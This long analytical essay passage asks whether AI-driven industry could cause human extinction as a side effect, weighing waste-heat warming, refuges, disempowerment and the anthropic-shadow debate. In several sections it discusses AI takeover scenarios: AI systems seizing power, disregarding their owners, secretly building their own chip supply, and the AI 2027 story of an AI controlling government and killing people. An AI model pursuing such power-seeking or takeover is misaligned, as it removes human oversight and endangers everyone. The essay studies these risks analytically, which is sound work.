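With 50 such refuges, the chance that all of them fail falls to about 1 in 70,000. But whether the refuges fail independently matters more than how many there are. If there is a 1 in 100 chance of something that destroys all of them at once, such as a much larger rise in temperature than anyone expected, adding more refuges can't reduce the risk below 1 in 100.

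Most of the dangers of warming are local. A drought in Siberia needn't coincide with one in Patagonia, for example. This is a strong reason to think that climate change would leave survivors somewhere. But a machine economy that spread over all the land, or kept releasing more heat until the poles were as hot as the tropics, would make every refuge fail.

Surviving in small numbers would also mean surviving without much modern technology. A country of 50 million people could perhaps keep making air conditioners and repairing its power stations, but a few thousand people could not. They would need somewhere to live and farm without modern industry, so the minimum population matters only if such a place still exists.

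### What people would need in order to adapt

80,000 Hours thinks people could very probably adapt to 13°C of warming with better buildings, widespread air conditioning and more construction in cooler regions. This assumes they would have enough energy for cooling, suitable land, machinery, trade to supply spare parts and food, and time to build. These assumptions are reasonable for climate change, because people would still own almost everything. In Mongabay's *Global warming already impacts daily lives around the globe, study finds* (2026), the climate scientist Drew Shindell warns that adaptation will get riskier as people become "highly reliant on artificial cooling", but he also says well-functioning countries can mostly adapt to the changes so far.

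If machines owned most resources, or could outbid people for them, each assumption would need a new argument. The assumption about energy might be the easiest to defend. An economy using 330 times as much energy as today's would use about 6,600 terawatts, and keeping everyone cool would take 4 terawatts, less than a thousandth of that. People with even a small, secure share of such an economy could buy all the cooling they wanted. Governments could also tax the economy and provide cooling for free.

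But people who depended on wages might have no way to pay for cooling if machines did all the work. In past famines, people have starved near food for sale because they couldn't afford it. People without property could likewise die of heat beside a power station with plenty of electricity, if nobody else was willing to pay for their cooling.

Land might be harder to keep than energy, because people can't make more of it. Industry that needed to shed a lot of heat might prefer the same cool regions people would want to move to. Solar panels would compete with people less for those regions, since panels produce more power in sunnier places. Landowners could refuse to sell, but only while courts and police upheld their rights. Those who sold would become rich but would then depend on others to grow their food.

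AI-driven industry could improve machinery and trade. Robots that could build factories could presumably also build insulated houses, greenhouses and air conditioners much faster than people could. However, people who depended on those factories, as in Critch and Russell's production web scenario, would be in trouble if the factories stopped making things for them, because human-run suppliers might have gone out of business long before.

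People could have very little time to adapt. 80,000 Hours expects 13°C of warming to take decades even if the clouds break up, but waste heat from industry that kept doubling every year could eventually add 10°C in four or five years. People might manage if the machines helped them prepare, but they could hardly rebuild their cities and farms that quickly on their own.

80,000 Hours also argues that much of the Earth's land would still be habitable after 13°C of warming, even if people didn't adapt. This argument doesn't depend on air conditioning or trade, but it does assume that people could reach that land and stay there, and that warming would stop at around 13°C. The direct estimate of less than 1 in 1,000,000 combines these assumptions with the small chance of getting that hot. Applying that estimate to a machine economy means assuming that people could still buy electricity, keep their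 farms and stop the planet from getting much hotter.

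## Whether those causing the damage need a habitable planet

Warming is much easier for people to stop if those causing it also have to live on the planet. Everyone who burns coal needs food, water and bearable temperatures, so polluters have more reason to stop as the damage grows. Machines can work in conditions that would kill a person, and an economy that no longer needed people might keep heating the planet well beyond what people could survive.

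### How shared damage limits pollution

In the earlier example of a hundred equal countries, a country that burned a tonne of coal gained $50 and bore only a hundredth of the damage. If the damage grew from $200 to more than $5,000 a tonne as the planet got hotter, that country's own share would exceed $50, and it would stop burning coal even if no other country did. Countries that depend on the same climate can therefore do a great deal of harm, but not an unlimited amount.

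Machines would also have some reason to limit the heat. Chips and motors are harder to cool in hotter air, and no electronics would survive the 1,100°C of a runaway greenhouse. But machines might not act soon enough to protect people, because industry's heat output would be enough to cause 10°C of warming one or two doublings before it risked a runaway.

An AI that killed everyone today would soon stop working too, because machines still need people. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, points out that people run the power grid and that the chips in data centres last only five to seven years. Only a few companies can carry out each step of making new chips, and much of the knowledge is in their engineers' heads.

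AI Impacts adds that a machine would have to practise these skills before relying on them, and that people could easily notice it making chips or maintaining its own grid. This is more reassuring about an AI that plots in secret than about an economy that automates openly, because companies would build robot-run chip factories to make money, and few people would see them as a warning.

### Institutions that serve people because they need them

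Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that governments and companies depend on people in a similar way. Voters and customers can demand good treatment, but institutions also look after people because they can't function without them. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers with wages to spend. Systems that failed to meet people's basic needs have eventually collapsed, but that might no longer happen if machines did the work and the fighting.

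In the milder future they describe, people stay rich but have less and less influence over the economy. In the worse one, AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, and markets stop supplying some necessities. This could happen without anyone planning it, even if every AI system followed its instructions. Attempts to fix it could also backfire. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would rely on those payments, but the government would no longer depend on its people.

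Their best evidence comes from "rentier states", which are funded largely by oil or similar income and so have less need to please taxpayers. This is good evidence that people could lose political power, but not that they would lose their lives. Several Gulf monarchies spend heavily on citizens whose taxes they don't need, and their rulers, being human, need a habitable climate too.

Jedlička (2026), *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only the feedback that makes matters worse. They show a society "sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition", although new technologies have often provoked organised resistance. The objection is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do discuss protest, and argue that automated police and surveillance could prevent it. But that would work only if people stayed fairly quiet until those systems were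 in place. Jedlička expects the prospect of very advanced AI to cause upheaval. That upheaval could start a response before any damage was visible, but it could also start a conflict that made both sides build faster.

Writers also disagree about how much control voting would give people. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal responsibility for what AI systems do, expects people to keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) agrees that people would keep their votes, but expects the real decisions to move to automated processes that people no longer know how to challenge. For the climate, the test is whether a government could enforce an order to close a factory.

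### Could a small minority prevail?

Critch expects 1% to 10% of people to tolerate being replaced and to gain power as it happens. Growth alone could give them some of that power. AI 2027, a 2025 scenario by a group of forecasters, says that the human economy doubles about every 20 years and that a robot economy might double in about one year. Suppose people who don't mind extinction own 5% of all wealth and put it into robot industry, while everyone else stays in the ordinary economy. The minority would own more than everyone else after about four and a half years. If they started with 1%, it would take seven years.

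However, most wealth belongs to people who don't want to die, and they could buy shares in robot industry too. They would then own most of it and could vote to limit its pollution, though this would cost them money.

In AI 2027, that opposition never forms. America and China set up special zones where AI plans the factories and few regulations apply. Early investors become trillionaires, and nearly everyone else receives a luxurious income. By 2030 the robot economy is "growing too fast to avoid pollution", but the AI controls the government and the media, so it easily gets permission to expand into areas where people live. About three months later it kills everyone with biological weapons because people are in its way. The story shows how people might come to accept the pollution, but it is a weak example of extinction as a side effect, because the AI kills people deliberately rather than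 through pollution.

### What it would cost to spare people

An economy that didn't need people might still keep them alive because it would lose little by doing so. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argues this in a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?* (Soares, 2023). He guesses that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion, and that keeping the Earth liveable would delay its growth by closer to a month than a year. He also thinks industrial by-products wrecking the climate are a more plausible danger than an AI enclosing the Sun. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, likewise expects a delay of less than a month and a loss of well under a billionth of the AI's resources.

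The cost is so small because they compare it with everything that machines could ever reach in space. Distant galaxies are moving away, so an AI that started later could reach fewer of them. If the reachable amount shrank by one part in ten billion a year, a month's delay would cost:

1/12 × 1/10,000,000,000 ≈ 1 in 120 billion

Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, gives a similar figure for the Earth's sunlight, although he draws the opposite conclusion from it. The Earth has a radius of 6,400 kilometres and is 150 million kilometres from the Sun, so the share of the Sun's light that it catches is:

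6,400² / (4 × 150,000,000²) ≈ 1 in 2.2 billion

These figures are for an economy that has spread far beyond the Earth. The climate would be in danger earlier, while most industry was still on the ground, and sparing people would then take a larger share of industry's output. At 330 times present energy use, industry would use 6,600 terawatts, and keeping everyone cool would take about 4 of them. If people also had to grow all their food indoors under lamps, and each watt of food took 100 watts of electricity, feeding 8 billion people at about 100 watts each would take another 80 terawatts. The total of 84 terawatts is about 1.3% of industry's power. Giving up that much permanently would set an economy that doubled every year back by about a week. Building the shelters would add to the delay, but the result is still roughly in line with Christiano's guess.

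Protecting the planet itself could take longer. To keep waste heat from adding more than 3°C of warming, energy use on Earth would have to stay below about 100 times today's level. If it doubled every year, it would reach that limit in under seven years. After that, industry would have to grow in space or block some of the sunlight. The limit would cause very little delay if factories in space were ready by then, but a two-year delay if they needed another two years. Greenblatt therefore thinks that an AI with only a slight wish to keep people alive might boil the oceans and house the survivors in a shelter, making Earth uninhabitable without causing human extinction.

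### Would anyone pay?

Yudkowsky replies that someone who owned the Sun's whole output could easily spare the Earth's sunlight but would still need a reason to do so. That sunlight would be to them what $77 is to Bernard Arnault, a businessman with $170 billion. Arnault could easily give a stranger $77, but he would do so only if he wanted to.

Trade would not necessarily save people either, even though two countries can both gain from trade when one of them makes everything more efficiently. Yudkowsky points out that this result assumes the weaker side goes on existing. After cars arrived, many horses' work was no longer worth the cost of their hay. If machines could produce more from a piece of land than its inhabitants could offer in trade, the machines would gain more by taking the land.

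Soares argues that a completely indifferent AI would take anything worth more than the effort of collecting it. He recalls, but has not rechecked, that burning the living things on a square metre of ground yields about ten times as much energy as the sunlight that falls there in a day. Christiano considers this energy negligible because it can be collected only once.

Yudkowsky and Soares are right that complete indifference would probably be fatal. Christiano mainly doubts that an AI would be completely indifferent. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting the environment and many other causes that do little for them. He thinks an AI could easily end up caring that much about the species that made it. Soares answers that getting an AI to care even slightly about people is almost as hard as getting it to share their values fully.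 An AI that cared about something like humans might also replace them with a version it preferred.

The way people treat other species supports both sides. People pay for nature reserves, but they have also wiped out many species by clearing land, even though plenty of them cared at least slightly about wildlife. Greenblatt concedes that human organisations are very bad at acting on tiny priorities, though he thinks AI systems might do better.

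He gives an 85% chance that AI systems which had seized power would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive. They might care themselves, or expect someone else, such as aliens, to reward them for it. He puts the chance that a motive like this would fail to protect people at 15%, after allowing for the possibility that it was strong. The chance that it exists and works is then:

0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 72%

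That leaves 28%, which he lowers to about 25% because some AI systems might not want rapid growth. The 25% is his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion would kill a large share of humanity after an AI takeover, and he puts the chance of extinction by that route at 15%. One reader of his notes put the chance that AI systems would care even a little at no more than 10% to 15%. Using 15% instead of 85% in the same formula would give an 87% chance of disaster. Nobody has evidence that comes close to settling whether 15% or 85% is closer to the truth.

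### When a month matters

Even AI systems that wanted to spare people might not do so if they were competing. A month's delay would cost all of them together about 1 in 120 billion of what they could eventually have. But if two rivals both doubled their industry every year, and only one paused for a month, the other would end up 6% larger:

2^(1/12) ≈ 1.06

If industry doubled every two weeks, the rival would end up about four and a half times as large, which could decide a war. Christiano thinks conflict between AI systems is the most likely reason people would die after a takeover. Countries face the same problem with coal.

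Rivals could avoid this competitive pressure by agreeing to pause together, since neither would then fall behind. In AI 2027, the American and Chinese systems go further and design a single successor to replace them both. Soares doubts the contest would last long, because he suspects one AI would quickly gain a decisive lead. The winner would then have no competitive reason to sacrifice people, and people's survival would depend on whether it cared about them.

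### How fast industry would have to grow

Climate change has been slow enough for governments to respond, however badly. They adopted the first global climate treaty in 1992, and emissions had roughly levelled off by 2025. A response that took 33 years would be far too slow if automated industry grew as fast as some people expect.

Suppose people recognise the danger when industry releases enough heat for 1°C of eventual warming, and have to stop it before it releases enough for 10°C. Energy use would grow tenfold in between, which takes 3.3 doublings:

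time to respond ≈ 3.3 × doubling time

| If the response takes | Industry outruns it by doubling faster than every | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| 33 years | 10 years | 7% |
| 10 years | 3 years | 26% |
| 1 year | 3.6 months | 900% |

According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, most economists expect AI to add a few percentage points to growth at best. If energy use grew by 5% a year, people would have 47 years to act, and even a response as slow as the one to climate change might be in time. If energy use doubled every year, they would have a little over three years.

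Governments can act much faster than they have on the climate. In early 2020 they closed large parts of their economies within weeks to slow the spread of covid-19. They could do this because companies obeyed them, and because the disease was already killing people.

Waiting for visible harm from waste heat would be a mistake. If industry doubled every year, and each watt of surplus heat warmed the planet as fast as it does now, industry would be releasing about 29 watts per square metre by the time its heat had warmed the planet by 1°C. That is more than twice the rate needed to eventually warm the planet by 10°C. People would have to act on measurements of energy use while the weather still seemed normal.

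Slowing AI development would also gain time. Semafor reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's research group, which produced AI 2027, is now calling for the United States and China to pause frontier AI research temporarily while developers work out how to proceed safely. A pause would gain more time if it came before machines could run industry, because a few years later people might no longer be able to enforce it.

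### Disobedient machines and obedient ones

If AI systems disregarded their owners, the number and wealth of people opposed to extinction would matter little. Human survival would depend on the AI systems' goals and whether they were competing. Christiano and Greenblatt's argument about cost is mainly relevant to this case, and Greenblatt's 15% applies only if AI systems have already seized power.

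If AI systems obeyed competing owners, those owners would still need a planet they could live on. A few owners might agree to limit warming more easily than nearly 200 countries, and each would bear a larger share of the damage. But they could buy cooled buildings and land near the poles, so they might tolerate far more warming than a farmer in India could survive.

The heat would cause extinction only if it killed the owners too. They might let that happen because they accepted extinction, as Critch expects some people to, or because they feared losing to a rival more than dying. They might also realise too late that their shelters would fail. If the shelters worked, and the owners survived with a few thousand staff and relatives, the result would be a global catastrophe but not extinction.

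The two cases could also merge. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to work too fast and at too large a scale for people to supervise closely, and think some systems might in effect own themselves. An owner who can't tell what the factories are doing has little more control than one whose AI disobeys. Making AI more obedient would help with the first case but would not stop owners from racing. A treaty between owners could stop the race, but only if their machines still obeyed them.

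## What a disaster short of extinction can show about extinction

Climate change could kill hundreds of millions of people and still leave billions alive. Some people cite it as a warning about AI-driven industry, and others cite it as a reason not to worry. Both groups use a disaster that probably won't kill everyone to predict whether AI-driven industry will.

### Three things that have to go wrong

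For industry to cause extinction as a side effect, competing actors would have to keep damaging the environment after clear warnings. The damage would have to reach a level that unprotected people couldn't survive anywhere on Earth. And people would have to fail to find or build any refuge that worked. If each chance takes the earlier failures as given:

risk = chance the damage continues × chance it becomes lethal everywhere × chance that no refuge works

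With some invented numbers:

0.3 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.006, or about 1 in 170

Climate change is mainly evidence about the first number, the probability that the damage would continue, because it shows well-informed governments allowing pollution that harms them all. Suppose someone therefore raises that number from 0.3 to 0.6. The risk doubles to 0.012, or about 1 in 83. If the damage were certain to continue, the risk would still be only 1 in 50.

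Doubling the probability from 0.3 to 0.6 may also be too large an increase. It multiplies the odds by 3.5, so the world's record on climate change would have to be 3.5 times as likely in a world where people will let AI-driven industry continue unchecked as in one where they will restrain it. The record is mixed, since emissions have roughly levelled off, so it might not be such strong evidence.

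Disagreements about the other numbers can matter far more. Someone who puts the chance of lethal damage at 0.001 instead of 0.1 gets a risk of about 1 in 17,000, and no evidence about broken climate promises would make up the difference.

The risk is sure to no more than double only if the other two numbers stay the same, and they might not. Governments that can't cut emissions may also be bad at building shelters. Suppose there is an even chance that governments are competent. If they are, there is a 10% chance that the damage continues and a 10% chance that the refuges fail. If they aren't, the chances are 50% and 30%. With a 10% chance of lethal damage either way, the overall risk is 0.8%. Someone convinced by climate change that governments are incompetent would raise it to 1.5%. That is a 1.9-fold increase, while the chance that the damage continues rises 1.7-fold, from 30% to 50%. The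 difference is fairly small, unless incompetence makes refuges much more likely to fail than this example assumes.

Climate change also shows that damage can continue without making extinction likely. People have kept polluting despite the warnings, so the first number is already 1. In his model of death from 10°C of warming, Halstead assumes that no refuge would work, so the last number is also 1. He still estimates the risk at only 1 in 3 million because he thinks warming is so unlikely to reach 10°C.

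### When surviving one disaster is reassuring

The opposite inference is that if people can almost certainly survive climate change, they can probably survive pollution from AI-driven industry as well.

Halstead's figure gives this little support, because it depends on a forecast about coal and not on human resilience. 80,000 Hours' argument that people could live through 13°C of warming is more useful here.

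But surviving one level of damage is good evidence only about similar levels. Suppose some level of warming would kill everyone, and that this level is equally likely to be anywhere between 5 and 25°C. Surviving 3°C would then teach people nothing about the lethal level, because they had already assumed it was at least 5°C. Surviving 10°C would lower the chance that 13°C is lethal from 40% to 20%, but would lower the chance that 20°C is lethal only from 75% to 67%.

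Surviving a few disasters also doesn't rule out a modest risk of extinction. If each of five planet-wide crises had a 50% chance of causing extinction, people would have only a 1 in 32 chance of surviving all five, so their survival would be strong evidence against a risk that high. But if the chance were 5% in each crisis, they would survive all five 77% of the time.

The reassuring inference works best if AI-driven industry faces the same physical limits as today's industry and leaves people equally able to adapt. AI could make the economy several times larger while it still runs mostly on fossil fuels and sunlight and still belongs to people who need a habitable planet. In that case, the supply of fuel would limit the warming, and people could pay for cooling or move. The low estimates of extinction risk from climate change would then be a reasonable starting point, though faster growth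 would leave less time to respond.

Disasters short of extinction would be a poor guide to the extinction risk from an economy that ran on fusion and no longer needed people. Its heat output could keep rising past the point where a coal-powered economy would have run out of fuel, and people might not be able to buy electricity or keep their land.

### Thorstad's case for suspicion

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, doubts claims about extinction for a different reason. In his blog series "Exaggerating the Risks", he argues that many estimates of existential risk are far too high, and his first case study is Ord's climate estimate. Ord put the risk at 1 in 1,000, but when Halstead worked through the details, he struggled to get the direct risk above 1 in 100,000. If a widely cited estimate can shrink this much under scrutiny, similar claims about other dangers deserve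 suspicion.

The series later turned to other dangers, and *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, from December 2023, examines Ord's views on engineered pandemics. Thorstad had also reviewed a well-known report on power-seeking AI by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. Thorstad's own estimate of the risk was 0.00002%, or 1 in 5 million, so low that a commenter on the forum LessWrong "guffawed". On climate change, he says he is quite concerned about worst cases but thinks extinction is very unlikely even in those.

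His argument is a good reason to lower an estimate somewhat, but it can't make a large estimate tiny. Suppose someone estimates a 10% chance that AI-driven industry will cause extinction, and this estimate is either about right or 100 times too high. If both are equally likely, the risk is about 5%. If the climate example makes it 80% likely that the estimate is too high, the risk falls to about 2%. Even at 99%, the risk is about 0.2%, and half of that comes from the 1% chance that the estimate is right.

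Thorstad also did not choose climate change at random. He says he started there because climate risks are among the easiest to study empirically, and because a frequently cited estimate seemed much too high. Anyone who picks an example because it looks exaggerated will probably find exaggeration. He acknowledges that evidence about AI and engineered pandemics is harder to get. That makes high estimates of those risks less trustworthy, but also harder to disprove.

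One reader defended Ord by arguing that he adjusted a general prior probability of human extinction, whereas Halstead built up a detailed analysis of scenarios. If that is right, the fall from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 comes partly from a change of method. Someone who prefers Ord's method could accept all of Halstead's climate science and still keep a higher estimate.

The best reply to Thorstad is that each danger has to be judged on its own mechanism. Halstead's report, *Climate change and longtermism*, starts its analysis with greenhouse gas emissions, but a fusion-powered economy might emit very little. Ord's reasons for lowering his estimate are also about the climate, namely a less alarming emissions path and a narrower range for climate sensitivity. The narrower range should also make extreme warming from a given amount of waste heat less likely, but it doesn't limit how much heat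 machines could release.

Still, doubt about one estimate can be a reason to doubt another that relies on the same kind of reasoning. Much of Ord's climate figure was an allowance for the possibility that scientists had missed something. If most of someone's estimate for AI-driven industry is a similar allowance, the climate example is a fair reason to discount it. But a critic of an estimate calculated from how fast factories could copy themselves needs to find a mistake in the calculation.

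Thorstad has made a related complaint about the quality of the evidence. On the podcast Into AI Safety in October 2025, he said he was often asked to answer forum posts, Discord chats and blog posts about AI risk, when he wanted to respond to serious, peer-reviewed papers. Much of the case for side-effect extinction is also in blog posts and stories, so it needs careful checking, though its calculations can still be correct.

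He also criticised the "singularity hypothesis", which holds that machine intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until it far exceeds that of humans. The argument about overheating doesn't depend on this hypothesis. Industry that doubled every year would release enough heat for 10°C of warming in under nine years, even if its machines were never much more intelligent than the people they replaced.

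### Why people never find their own extinction in the record

Every disaster in human history has left survivors, but if one had not, nobody would be here to study the record. This makes it hard to know how reassuring the record is.

In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue that people who rely on records of past disasters will underestimate the risk of the worst ones. Nobody could discover that an asteroid 100 kilometres wide had hit the Earth in the last million years, because after such an impact nobody would have existed to discover it. They call this hidden part of the possible past the anthropic shadow.

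They give an example with supervolcanoes. Suppose there is a 1 in 2 chance of an enormous eruption in each million years, and that humanity has a 1 in 10 chance of surviving one. Among worlds that still have people after a million years, the share that had an eruption is:

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 1/11

Survivors would therefore see eruptions at a rate of about 1 in 11, when the true chance was 5.5 times higher. The gap grows as eruptions become deadlier. For events that nobody could survive, Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should have no confidence in estimates based on the historical record.

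In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas argues that this is a mistake. He agrees that if the true rate is 1 in 2, survivors will probably see something like 1 in 11. But it doesn't follow that survivors who see 1 in 11 should believe the true rate is 1 in 2, because they also have to consider how unlikely they would have been to survive if eruptions were that common.

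Take a record of 11 periods with one eruption, which people survived. The chance of getting exactly this record is:

11 × 0.5¹¹ × 0.1 ≈ 0.0005 if the true rate is 1 in 2

11 × (1/11) × (10/11)¹⁰ × 0.1 ≈ 0.039 if the true rate is 1 in 11

The record is about 72 times as likely under the lower eruption rate as under the higher one. People had a 1 in 10 chance of surviving that one eruption at either rate, so once they know how many eruptions there were, their survival is no further evidence about the rate.

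The same numbers show the error in the shadow argument. Surviving all 11 periods is about 280 times as likely with the lower rate, but given that people survived, seeing as many as one eruption is about four times as likely with the higher rate. Thomas thinks writers on the anthropic shadow have focused on the second, smaller effect and neglected the larger one.

Thomas's other argument compares Jack, who lives on Earth, with Jill, who lives on Mars, where there is no danger from volcanoes. Jill learns everything Jack knows about the Earth's eruptions. A fatal eruption in the Earth's past would have prevented Jack from existing but not Jill, so she could have discovered one. She should therefore treat the record as ordinary evidence. Thomas thinks Jack should reach the same conclusion, since he has the same evidence about the volcanoes.

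Ćirković and colleagues' reasoning resembles the familiar point that someone whose fishing net has six-inch holes will catch only big fish, and so learns nothing about whether the pond has small ones. Thomas replies that it depends on how the net came to have those holes. If somebody designed it to catch every fish in the pond, the big holes are evidence that there are no small fish. In the same way, the existence of people after billions of years is evidence that deadly events are rare.

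Thomas's argument seems right about volcanoes, but it relies on an assumption philosophers dispute, about what someone can learn from being one particular person when a disaster affects how many people will ever live. Suppose Jill began by knowing only that she was *someone*. Learning which person she was would make worlds with fewer people seem more likely, including those where the Earth's people died out early. Thomas thinks ordinary reasoning about chances shouldn't depend on imagining such a strange starting point.

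If he is right, the Earth's hot past is better evidence against a runaway greenhouse than it first appears. Goldblatt and colleagues pointed out that a runaway would have left nobody to find traces of it. But a Martian who learned that the Earth had once averaged 36°C without its oceans boiling would count that as evidence against a runaway at such temperatures, and people on the Earth can do the same. The evidence still comes from only a few hot periods on one planet, none of which included modern industry.

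The disagreement over the anthropic shadow hardly matters for AI-driven industry. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years. In a 2019 study that Thomas discusses, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall found that surviving this long would be about a million times more likely if the natural extinction rate were 1 in 100 million a year than if it were 7 in 100,000. But no machine economy existed in any of those years, so our survival can't show how dangerous one would be, with or without an anthropic shadow. Ćirković and colleagues themselves say that deep history generally reveals little about dangers that people create.

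### Species that lost their habitat

But people have seen other species go extinct. When people cleared forests and drained wetlands for farms and towns, they destroyed the only homes of some species, usually without wanting to kill them. Because people survived these extinctions, they can count them, just as Jill could find a fatal eruption on the Earth, so the record has no anthropic shadow.

Dave Rollo, who campaigns against the pursuit of endless economic growth, applies this to AI in *Growth Mania and the AI Extinction Threat*. He argues that a superintelligence would need materials and energy for its own purposes. Human demand for both has driven many species to the brink of extinction, and he thinks a superintelligence's demand could likewise push people "to the margins".

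According to Rollo, humans and their livestock now make up 95% of the weight of all mammals. This shows how thoroughly one species can take over a planet, but it is a poor measure of extinction. Part of the change came from breeding more cattle, which would raise the percentage even if no wild animal died. Most wild mammal species also still exist. Only about 100 of roughly 6,500 mammal species have died out since 1500, and many of those lived on islands, where hunting and introduced predators caused many of the losses.

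The losses may get much worse. The United Nations-backed biodiversity panel IPBES estimated in 2019 that about 1 million of perhaps 8 million animal and plant species were at risk of extinction. It found that changes in land use had done more harm to nature on land than any other cause.

Habitat loss is a closer precedent for AI than climate change is in one important way, because the people clearing the land didn't need the species that lived there. A farmer who drains a marsh to grow wheat can get rich while the marsh's frogs die out. People who cause climate change also depend on the climate, which gives them a reason to stop. Habitat loss is also evidence about all three things that have to go wrong, since the clearing continued, it destroyed everything some species needed, and those species had nowhere else to go.

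It fits worse because many of the victims lived in very small areas. Ecologists often estimate the effect of clearing with a simple rule, in which the share of species that survive is roughly the fourth root of the share of habitat that remains. If people clear 90% of a forest:

0.1^0.25 ≈ 0.56

As a rough rule, about 56% of a habitat's species can survive even an enormous loss of its area. The species that die out tend to be those whose whole range was cleared. Humans live on every continent, so industry would have to make nearly all of the land unusable to put them in the same position.

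People can also bargain and plan, which the frogs could not. They can buy land, go to court or build greenhouses, and they could start years before the land ran out. These advantages would shrink if machines controlled the courts and owned most of the wealth, but people would first have to lose the control and wealth they have now.

Rats and crows have done well in a world run by people, partly because they eat almost anything and live almost anywhere. They also benefited because people kept the air breathable and the temperature bearable for their own sake. Machines might not need either, so a world run by machines could become uninhabitable even for humans, who are more adaptable than rats or crows.
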